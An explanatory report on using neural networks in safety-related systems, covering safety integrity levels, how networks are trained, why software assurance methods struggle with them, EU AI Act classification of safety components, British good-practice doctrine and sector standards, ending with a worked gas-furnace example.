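# Good practice for neural networks in safety-related systems, and what non-specialists need to know

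## When a neural network is safety-related, and why ordinary software rules do not fit it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to example data. Programmers write the code that fits these numbers and calculates with them, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to tell a person from a pallet, or a healthy bearing from a worn one. A safety-related system is one that people rely on to prevent harm, or whose failure can cause it. Examples include emergency shutdown systems, interlocks on machine guards, railway signalling and many medical devices. Developers have begun to put neural networks into such systems or next to them.

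Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Engineers in this field specify what a system must do, build it to that specification, and then check that it complies. Neural networks fit this process badly, and ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed the problem in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the same text, issued for use in India. ISO/IEC found that, when the report was written, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and some of them forbade it outright.

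### Hazards, risks and safety functions

The vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For a pressure vessel, the compressed gas is the hazard and a rupture is the hazardous event. The risk depends on how often such a vessel would rupture and who would be near it.

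A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. In a slide overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives a model specification: to prevent a certain vessel from rupturing, a certain valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, at safety integrity level 2 with a risk reduction of 150. The hazard analysis supplies what the valve should do, and the risk assessment supplies how reliably it should do it.

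Safety integrity levels, or SILs, are four bands of required reliability. IEC 61508 sets them as follows.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
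| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The demand figures apply to functions that rarely have to act, at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly figures apply to functions that act often or all the time, such as holding a robot below a speed limit. The highest hourly rate allowed for SIL 1 is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 11 years of running, and the highest for SIL 4 to one in about 11,000 years.

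The risk reduction factor is simply one divided by the probability of failure on demand. IEC takes a plant where, with no protection, an accident would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function with a factor of 80 stretches that to once in 800 years. The accident is as deadly as before, only rarer. (A caption on the same slide puts the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band. By the table it is SIL 1.)

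A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, which includes the sensor, the logic and the valve or brake. Buying a neural network labelled "SIL 2" therefore isn't enough to make the function SIL 2.

The levels also cover two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from parts wearing out. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a wrong specification or a software error, and only a change to the design or procedures removes them. A network's mistakes are mostly systematic, even though they look random from outside. A network with the same weights and input will normally produce the same wrong output every time, and so will an identical spare.

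### How a network gets its weights

In the 1990s a team from Aston University and the ship-safety assessors Lloyd's Register worked out how to assess safety-related neural networks. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, compares two ways of modelling a marine engine. Conventionally, an engineer would work out the physics, turn it into equations and program a simulation, in principle without needing an engine. The other way is to record data from a real engine and adjust a general-purpose model until it reproduces the relationships in the data.

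A neural network is a general-purpose model of this kind, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, f. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and constant b, a unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Almost everything specific to the task is in the weights and constants, and a large network can have many millions of them.

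Training sets those numbers. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

A toy network has one weight, w, and its output is w times the input. In one training example, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. If w starts at 0.5, the output is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so increasing w slightly reduces the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and cuts the error to 1.44. Repeating these steps brings w close to 1.5, where the error is zero. Real training adjusts all the weights together, over thousands or millions of examples.

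When a network has many weights, its error has many low points, and training tends to settle in one near its random starting point. Two training runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights, and the two networks may disagree on some inputs. Nabney and colleagues recommend training several times from different starting points and recording the random seeds so that someone else can repeat the result.

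A low error on the training examples proves little about how well a neural network generalises, meaning how well it performs on inputs it was not trained on. Measurements contain noise, and a flexible network can fit both the engine's behaviour and the noise. Engineers call fitting the noise overfitting. Developers estimate how well the network generalises by testing it on data they kept out of training.

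Even a good test score holds only for inputs similar to those tested. The training data constrain a network's output where examples lie close together, but almost nothing constrains it where examples are sparse, and the network still produces an output. Questar, a sleep monitor that Nabney and colleagues assessed, had done well in thorough tests, including a comparison of 7,200 samples with charts of sleep stages. But it tended to label unfamiliar brain signals as "wakefulness", and it had no way to warn the clinician that a signal was unfamiliar.

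### Where software assurance loses its grip

If an ordinary program opens the relief valve, an assessor can check it against the specification of 2.6 bar and 2 seconds. A line in the code compares the measured pressure with 2.6 bar. The assessor can find that line, trace it to the requirement, test the program at 2.5 and 2.7 bar, and argue from the code that it does nothing unexpected between those pressures.

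A network that must stop a robot when a person enters its cell is hard to specify. "Stop for a person" is a clear goal, but nobody can write out which patterns of pixels make a person in every posture, in overalls, half hidden behind a crate or under a failing lamp. That difficulty is usually why the developers chose a network. Nabney and colleagues list the lack of a precise functional specification at the start as a basic difference from conventional development. According to ISO/IEC, the selection of training data, together with the error function, takes the specification's place in machine learning. If the examples contain nobody crouching, then in effect the network has no requirement about crouching people, and no document shows the gap.

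A neural network also lacks a traceable link from requirement to implementation. An assessor can open the file of weights, but no weight or group of weights corresponds in any readable way to "people in overalls". The routines that multiply and add are ordinary code, and existing standards can deal with them. Nabney and colleagues liken the training software to a compiler and the weights to machine code. The comparison is useful but makes the network seem easier to check than it is, because the weights come from a set of examples rather than from source text that a person can read.

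Without that link, engineers also cannot treat one risk at a time. In conventional software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which assessors can examine separately. Suppose the robot network misses people in yellow rain gear, and the team adds a thousand pictures of yellow rain gear and retrains it. Retraining may change all the weights. It may not fix the fault, and it may spoil the network's previously correct response to people kneeling. ISO/IEC call this the non-separability of behaviour. In practice, engineers have to recheck all earlier test results after every repair.

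Neural networks are also harder to test than ordinary software. Programmers test against the description of the problem and against the structure of the code, for instance by measuring how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software, the structure of the code roughly matches the structure of the problem. ISO/IEC point out that most models learned from data lack this match, so many established test methods become inefficient or do not work at all.

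Finally, training data determine a neural network's behaviour, so the network can go wrong even when the software has not changed. For example, a maintenance crew might replace a sensor with a newer model that has a slightly different voltage offset, or a network trained on summer camera images might receive images taken in winter light. In both cases, the inputs differ from the training examples. Because of this dependence on data, Nabney and colleagues treat the data as part of the program and want developers to control them as strictly as any other project document.

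None of this is unique to neural networks. Engineers have long fitted models to measurements, and the stability proof of an ordinary controller depends on a simplified model of the plant, which is why designers leave wide margins. Nabney and colleagues even see a possible advantage in networks, because they have to be assessed statistically and engineers usually argue safety in terms of failure probabilities anyway. ISO/IEC also accept that existing standards can cover a simple learned model if an engineer can analyse and verify its numbers. The difficulty begins when a model has too many weights for anyone to understand, as nearly every network that processes images does.

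Industries have separately reached similar conclusions. In aviation, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing certification standards fit machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

### Three roles for a network

How much this matters depends on the network's role in relation to the safety function. ISO/IEC distinguish three roles, and the pressure vessel can illustrate each.

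A network may perform the safety function itself. For example, it might infer from temperatures and flows that the pressure is nearing 2.6 bar and command the valve to open. If its output is wrong at that moment, the valve stays shut. The loop that must reduce risk by a factor of 150 therefore includes the network, with all the difficulties just described.

Alternatively, a network may run the plant while a conventional safety function protects it. Here the network adjusts the feed to get more product, and a simple pressure switch opens the valve if the pressure gets too high. The network can be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, provided the switch covers every dangerous state the network could cause.

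The vessel's safety also depends on the network not triggering the switch more often than the designers assumed. If the switch is needed once in 10 years and fails one time in 150, the vessel ruptures about once in 1,500 years. If the network raises output by driving the pressure to the limit once a year, the vessel ruptures about once in 150 years, even though the safety function is unchanged. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) notes that under IEC 61508 a control system that contributes significantly to safety can count as safety-related in its own right. Anyone who claims that a network is not safety-related because it only does control therefore needs to justify that claim.

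AI may instead help engineers design the safety function. They might use a model to choose the trip pressure, generate the controller's code or propose test cases. In that case, no learned model runs in the plant, but any mistake is already in the design when the plant starts up.

### The European Union's "safety component"

Lawyers draw the boundary differently. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, and a system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition.

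A component of a product or AI system counts as a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system" or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Both tests were already in the 2024 text. The amendment clarifies that, to meet the first test, the component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, determines that purpose. Legislators wanted to narrow the class because they thought the old wording could cover systems that posed little danger.

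Two new paragraphs in Article 6 clarify what counts as a safety component. The first excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under the second, AI is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That paragraph omits property, which the definition includes, so it is not obvious from the text whether an optimiser that could wreck a machine but injure nobody is a safety component.

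The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. They were published in May, before the amendment, but apply the same test of purpose. A vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop is a safety component because its purpose is protective. A system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance has a purely economic purpose, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or explosion. A system that only schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because it has no protective purpose and its malfunction would not create such a danger.

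A safety component is high-risk only if the legislation covering the product also requires third-party conformity assessment. The duties for such products apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by that date.

The legal and engineering definitions overlap only partly. IEC 61508 ties a safety function to a specific hazardous event and a required reliability. The EU definition sets no numerical requirement and covers only components of products or of AI systems.

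### Four cases on the boundary

A camera on a building site flags workers without helmets and alerts a supervisor. It does not put any equipment into a safe state, and a worker it misses is no worse off than on a site without a camera, so it is a useful extra. It becomes safety-related once the site relies on it, for example by cutting the supervisor's rounds or by counting the camera as a control in the risk assessment. A missed helmet is then a failure of a protective measure. Under EU law, the camera's purpose is clearly to prevent injury, but a free-standing camera is probably not a component of any regulated product. It very likely becomes one if it is wired to a hoist so that the hoist will not start while a bare head is in view. A camera that watches employees may also be high-risk because the AI Act separately lists certain systems for managing workers.

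A maintenance predictor estimates when parts will wear out. The European Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work may lead to physical harm. A predictor for a crane's brakes is therefore safety-related, while one for a packaging conveyor may affect only downtime. Other parts fall between these cases because a safety function should catch their failure. If the predictor misses a worn feed pump and the pressure surges more often, the relief valve has to act more often, with the effect on rupture frequency worked out above. ISO/IEC treat such a change in the demand rate as an indirect effect on safety, which is a lesser role than performing the safety function but still needs analysis. The effect of a miss also depends on what the predictor replaces. If it only adds inspections to a fixed schedule, a miss does little harm, but if the company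 drops the schedule, nobody inspects the part that the predictor missed.

A neural network that recommends settings to an operator can be safety-related even if the operator has the authority to refuse. Suppose it gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations. An operator who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to one in 10,000. If the operator always agrees, the rate stays at one in 1,000, and the network has the same influence on the plant as an automatic controller. IEC lists decision-support tools among safety-related systems where wrong results affect safety, so in engineering terms the network fairly clearly qualifies. The new EU exclusion for "user assistance" does not apply if the network's failure would endanger people. For the separate list of high-risk uses, the European Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring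 human involvement. A person's presence does not always help, either. ISO/IEC describe a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going so slowly, unaware that there is black ice on the road.

A language model might draft a risk assessment that an engineer then edits and signs. The model is not part of a product and controls nothing, so it falls outside the EU definition. Its role is closest to the design role, but it is used even earlier, because the risk assessment determines which safety functions will exist and how reliable they must be. If the draft leaves out a hazard and the engineer doesn't notice, no one specifies a safety function for it, and the plant can still pass every later test.

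A study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cited by the IEC, gives some evidence of how much such omissions matter. It examined 34 incidents involving control systems and found that the primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, more than in any other phase. The sample is small and includes only incidents, so the percentage is not a failure rate. The finding is still a good reason to treat the model's draft as safety-related work, and to have someone who knows the plant look for hazards independently before reading the draft.

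## What counts as good practice, and which documents set it out

Once engineers have established that a network is safety-related, they have to control its risks by methods that a regulator will accept. British regulators call a method "good practice" only if somebody has judged it adequate for a given kind of case. Publishers use "good practice" and "best practice" more loosely for a great deal of advice about neural networks, so the label alone doesn't show that a method meets the regulators' standard.

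### The British meaning of the term

British law on safety at work mostly sets goals. A company must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this means weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. In the great majority of cases, inspectors refer to good practice that HSE has already settled in discussion with stakeholders, rather than doing this weighing from scratch.

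In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), HSE defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a company applies them appropriately to a relevant case. A neural network developer's method may not meet this definition. HSE may never have considered the method, or may have accepted it for a network that advises an operator, while the developer's network closes a valve. The developer may also apply the method badly, for example by keeping test data separate, as the practice requires, but then adjusting the network until it passes that test.

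HSE's own guidance and its Approved Codes of Practice count as good practice. HSE may also recognise international standards, guidance from other government departments, and guidance from trade associations or professional institutions. It may recognise unwritten practice too, if an industry has defined and established it well. An ISO standard therefore counts as good practice only if HSE accepts it for the case in hand. HSE uses the term "best practice" differently, usually for a standard of control above the legal minimum.

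HSE also expects a practice to favour removing a hazard, or controlling it with physical engineering, over procedures and protective equipment. The practice should have a clear scope and be specific enough to follow. Suppose a trade association's guidance allows a neural network to misread a vessel's pressure as long as an operator double-checks every reading. HSE would have good reason to reject that guidance, because it relies on a procedure where a pressure switch could control the hazard.

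Approved codes have the most legal force. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. Ordinary guidance does not shift the burden of proof to the company. The Health and Safety Commission, which has since merged with HSE, explained in *Management of health and safety at work* that companies are free to ignore its guidance, but that those that follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. HSE has no approved code on neural networks.

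These inspector guidelines are old, and HSE (2025) is reviewing them. It does not intend to change the principles of the wider risk framework they support.

### What a developer may claim

A company might sell a neural network that uses camera images to stop a robot when someone enters the robot's cell. The claims the company can truthfully make in its brochure depend on the kind of document it followed.

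The company must follow the law whether or not the brochure mentions it. Safety laws often specify the required result but not how to engineer it, so "complies with the law" is a claim about the finished product and its paperwork. The company needs something more detailed than the law to support that claim.

A standard usually provides that detail in the form of requirements. If the company claims that its stop function meets IEC 61508 at SIL 2, an assessor can check the claim against the standard's requirements, but the claim covers nothing beyond them. In July 2026 the British standards body BSI published BS EN 18286. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act's rules on quality management. The company can use it to show that it documents, validates and reviews its work in an orderly way, but not that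 the camera detects people in poor light.

In the EU, a standard can also create a legal "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a product meeting the standard satisfies the legal requirements that the standard covers. This applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, so a company should check for the reference before relying on the standard.

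TR 5469, which much of the engineering analysis above draws on, is a technical report. Its stated scope is to describe properties, risk factors and available methods. It contains no requirements, so it is meaningless for a company to say that its system "complies with TR 5469". The company may say that it worked through the risk factors and used certain methods, and it should name them. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition is labelled "Indian Standard", but it contains no requirements either.

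Drafts support even less, because ISO/IEC print a warning on working and committee drafts that the text may change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. Drafts must also pass later votes. According to ISO (2026), a draft International Standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. A company can say that it used a draft of a certain date, but it should expect to redo some work when the final text appears.

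Some documents are only advice, such as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) from the IET, a British professional body for engineers. Following it is some evidence of care, but the advice becomes good practice in the strict sense only if HSE recognises it.

The company may depart from good practice, but it then has to justify the alternative. Suppose the recognised way to guard the robot cell is a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. If the company wants to use its camera network instead, HSE will seek assurance that the risk is no greater than it would be with the light curtain. Showing that the camera network is safer than an older camera or an unguarded cell is not enough.

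Even full compliance with good practice may not be enough where one event could harm many people and the practice does not quite cover the circumstances. The company then has to look for further measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. In such high-consequence cases, HSE is most reluctant to rely on arguments about the probability of failure and gives more weight to sound engineering and operation. This is awkward for neural networks because assessors have to judge them statistically, which the Aston and Lloyd's Register team thought an advantage.

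### From the 1994 guidelines to the current drafts

Britain's Department of Trade and Industry published *Best Practice Guidelines for Neural Computing Applications* in 1994 as general advice for people building neural networks. Aston University and Lloyd's Register then worked on safety.

Paven (1996), whose thesis led to the Aston guidelines, restricted them to the two main kinds of network then in use, the multi-layer perceptron (the ordinary layered network described earlier) and the radial basis function network (whose units respond according to how close an input is to a stored point). Paven left out recurrent networks, which feed results back in as inputs, and methods that learn from examples that don't come with right answers. Paven argued that a framework covering every model might miss serious mistakes peculiar to one of them. The restriction was sensible, and it gave the guidelines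 the clear scope that HSE asks for. However, a developer of a recurrent network cannot claim to have followed them, and a developer of a modern language model would be applying them far beyond their intended scope.

In 1997, Nabney and colleagues reported the first results from trying the guidelines on two applications. They called for more standardisation and for more neural network developers to adopt good development practice. Evidently there was little settled practice for a regulator to recognise.

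HSE published Paulo Lisboa's *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks* in 2001. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper from soon afterwards, cites it as an extensive review of many fields of use. The later paper reports that safety-critical networks in medicine, process control and defence had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. The British rail safety body RSSB completed *The use of neural networks in the rail industry* (2003), a project on the strengths, weaknesses and possible applications of neural networks.

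At the Safety-Critical Systems Club's symposium in February 2019, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) reported in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that proving such systems acceptably safe was still "considered impossible in the current state of the art". They meant networks that act in real time, as in autonomous vehicles and automated process control. A working group of the same club published safety assurance objectives for autonomous systems that year. The objectives set out what developers should demonstrate but leave the method open, which is reasonable while experts still disagree about methods. More detailed methods followed, including AMLAS, a University of York procedure for building a safety case for a learned component.

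### General industry: one old standard and three drafts

As of December 2026, most finished documents on neural networks contain descriptions or principles, and most of those that would set requirements are still drafts.

IEC 61508 is still the main standard for safety functions in general industry. Its second edition dates from 2010, and IEC committees have been working on a third. ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that would go further than TR 5469. A technical specification ranks below an International Standard, and committees use it when a subject is still developing.

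*Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, gives the scope of part 1, which would set requirements for all three of the roles described earlier, from performing a safety function to helping engineers design one. Companies are meant to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so they could not meet it and ignore IEC 61508. Part 2 is guidance. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it also considers how security threats affect safety and comes from a joint group of the international committees on AI and on functional safety. Part 3 gives examples, and ISO/IEC closed voting on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. Companies cannot yet claim compliance with any of the three parts.

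### The EU's dates, and the change for machinery

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly because the standards that companies need were late and national authorities were not ready. (The duty to support the AI literacy of staff already applies.)

The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's separate list, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product.

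Systems already on the market are exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards without new certification. A developer who plans to keep retraining a network might lose the exemption, because retraining may change all the weights.

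In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, almost none of those duties apply directly, and the product law has to include equivalent ones.

A maker of robot cells will therefore look for its duties in the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Union has told the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and robustness. They must also cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

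Until there are standards written specially for machines, a machine that meets the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act will also have the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers do not have to wait for the new standards.

### Road vehicles

ISO published PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues quickly to meet a need. ISO must later convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed a proposal for a new part 1 on definitions and concepts, so the vocabulary is still under discussion.

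In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, Wang (2026) reported in September that China's standards administration had approved the start of another project, an international standard on AI safety in cars, the first that China will lead. Chinese and American experts head it jointly, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere are taking part. Wang complains that existing standards contain only general principles, without detailed rules for autonomous driving. The new standard is supposed to set measurable limits and cover safety analysis, testing and monitoring in use.

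Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives an example of such a limit. An autonomous driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and engineers then divide that allowance among the AI subsystems and driving situations. This rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that IEC 61508 allows at SIL 1. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, it would permit ten failures a day. The comparison with IEC 61508 is rough because not every failure is dangerous, and a car that fails may pull over safely or hit a cyclist. The committee will have to define "failure" before anyone can judge whether the limit is strict.

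### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its AI rules in two steps. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the agency's summary, the proposal contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

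Until then, applicants mostly have EASA's concept papers to go on. These papers are guidance that shows what the agency is likely to ask for, and they include its approach to what it calls learning assurance. Issue 2, from March 2024, deals with AI that assists people or cooperates with them. EASA (2026) opened a proposed issue 3 for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

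The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is developing it with SAE International as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so if the standard appears on time, its first users will not have this material for about six months.

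### Medical devices and nuclear plant

Medical devices stay in Section A, so their makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. To limit duplication, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can relax because product law already protects people equally well. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which national regulators cooperate, issued *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* in 2025. It is a short set of guiding principles, and it becomes good practice in the British sense only where a regulator accepts it as satisfying the law. More technical guidance may follow, as ISO's *New work items* (2025) included a proposal for IEC TS 60601-4-1, a technical specification on medical electrical equipment.

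The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in 2024. The document is advisory, and an operator who wants to use a neural network still has to justify it under the plant's ordinary licensing rules.

| Sector | Document | Issuer | Status in December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
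| General industry | IEC 61508 | IEC | Final standard (2010); revision in progress | Electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems |
| General industry | TR 5469 | ISO/IEC | Final technical report (January 2024) | Description of risks and methods for AI in functional safety |
| General industry | TS 22440, parts 1–3 | ISO/IEC | Draft | Requirements, guidance and examples for AI in functional safety |
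| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | European Union | Final law, applies from January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Machines and their safety components |
| Road vehicles | PAS 8800 | ISO | Final specification (2024); new part 1 at proposal stage | Safety and AI in road vehicles |
| Road vehicles | China-led standard | International project | Start approved in 2026; no final text | Measurable limits for AI in autonomous driving |
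| Aviation | NPA 2025-07 | EASA | Draft rules; second proposal to come | AI trustworthiness |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE | Draft standard, due 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of machine learning in aircraft and ground systems |
| Medical devices | AI Act, with medical device law | European Union | Final law; high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | AI safety components and AI devices that need third-party assessment |
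| Medical devices | Good machine learning practice | Regulators' forum | Final principles (2025) | Development of devices that use machine learning |
| Nuclear plant | Joint considerations on AI | Canadian, UK and US regulators | Final advice (2024) | AI in nuclear applications |

### Can a practice be good before anyone has long experience of it?

Nobody has decades of experience with large image networks in safety functions. If good practice had to rest on that much experience, there would be no good practice for these networks for many years.

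Under HSE's definition, good practice must be judged to satisfy the law, and HSE's criteria for a well-formulated practice include no minimum time in service. HSE expects good practice to change as technology improves and as people learn more about a hazard. A new written practice can therefore count as good practice, but an unwritten one has to be established first.

HSE does, however, have to consider how well a measure controls risk, and for new methods this is often unknown. Suppose a network controls the pressure in a vessel, and a separate pressure switch opens the relief valve. Engineers know from long use how often such switches fail, and that does not depend on how the network works. They still have to check how often the network will trigger the switch, but fitting the switch can be good practice from the day the network starts up. Suppose instead that the developer replaces the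 switch with a second network, trained to detect when the first is operating in unfamiliar conditions. It may work very well, but nobody has long records of how many dangerous conditions such a monitor misses, so a regulator would have little basis for recognising it as an equal substitute.

A fair objection to waiting for experience is that networks change faster than the documents about them. EUROCAE published its first statement of concerns about AI in 2020 and hopes to finish the standard in 2026. The Aston guidelines covered the two network types that were common in 1996. A regulator who insists on a long record for each kind of network may approve practice for networks that nobody builds any more. This is a good reason to look for experience with the control measure, such as the independent switch, because it depends less on the type of network.

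Regulators can also approve a particular system before a general practice exists. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA was nearing its first approvals while still devising its rules. The first systems were likely to be ones that warn of a runway overrun, followed by ones that detect other traffic. Such an approval rests on evidence about one product in its own operating domain, so another company could learn from it but could not cite it as proof that the same methods are adequate in an aircraft that lands itself.

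Where no good practice exists, the work can still go ahead, but the company has to show for itself that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE has separate guidance for its staff on unusual activities of this sort. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE explains that where good practice fully meets the legal test, a company no longer needs to examine the individual risk, the costs and the technical feasibility explicitly, because others have already done so. If a regulator calls a method for neural networks "good practice" too early, companies will skip that examination before anyone has done it.

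## Specifying what the network must do and limiting what depends on it

A company that cannot point to recognised good practice has to start its safety argument from the hazard. It must work out what has to happen to prevent harm, and how often that protection may fail, before asking whether a neural network can do the job. The IET recommends writing the top-level requirement as if nobody had yet chosen a technology. It also warns against basing the requirement on whatever data the developers already have. Those data may not include the conditions that hurt people, but developers are tempted to rely on them because data are expensive.

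### From a hazard to a target

In a hypothetical example, the flame in a gas furnace occasionally becomes unstable. If the flame goes out while fuel keeps flowing, gas collects in the furnace and can explode. The developers want a network to examine images from a camera at the inspection window and cut the fuel when the flame is unstable.

Suppose engineers calculate in the hazard analysis that a dangerous amount of gas collects in four seconds. They might then require the system to shut the fuel valve within two seconds of the flame becoming unstable.

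For the required reliability, they start from plant records, which show about one dangerous instability in ten years, or 0.1 demands a year. Given the number of people who work nearby, the company decides that it can tolerate 0.0005 explosions a year, which is one in 2,000 years. If every missed demand causes an explosion, the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is

0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005.

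The function is allowed to fail on one demand in 200, or 0.005, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. This allowance covers the camera, the network and the valve together, so a valve that sticks on one demand in 500 would use 0.002 of the 0.005. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example gives the whole allowance to the network.

The target also depends on the demand rate, as it did for the pressure vessel. If changing the burner made the flame unstable once a year, the target would tighten to 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

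Developers still have to turn 0.005 into something they can measure. The figure applies to demands, and a demand here is a whole episode of instability. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 20 frames in the two seconds allowed, so classifying 99.5% of frames correctly doesn't show whether a network has met the target. Its errors might be spread so thinly that it still catches every episode, or they might all fall in one kind of episode that it always misses. Showing that a network meets 0.005 takes hundreds of independent test episodes, however many frames each contains.

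The developers also need a definition of "unstable" that doesn't depend on the network, such as a limit on measured pressure swings or the judgement of combustion specialists who review the recordings. Even a clear rule can miss exceptions. The IET gives the example of a rule that vehicles must not pass a red light, which is wrong when the signal is faulty or a police officer waves the traffic through. Start-up is a similar exception for the furnace, because any flame is unstable for the first few seconds. If the requirement ignores start-up, the network will either stop the furnace from ever lighting or learn from its examples to tolerate instability.

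False alarms need a target too. At ten frames a second, the network processes about 315 million frames in a year of continuous running. If an alarm on a single frame could cut the fuel, a false alarm rate of one in a million frames would shut the furnace down about 315 times a year. Operators would soon look for a way to bypass the network, and every restart risks igniting unburnt gas.

### Writing down the operating domain

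A failure probability only makes sense for stated conditions. EASA expects applicants to define those conditions but does not prescribe a format. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table that lists each condition, whether it is included or excluded, and its range. A more detailed table for the network itself adds the expected distribution of the data, the sensor that supplies them, and conditions that other parts of the system create, such as a dirty camera window.

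For the furnace, part of the finer table might look like this.

| Condition | Status | Range | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Included | Natural gas | Constant | Supply contract |
| Fuel | Excluded | Gas with over 5% hydrogen | – | Gas analyser |
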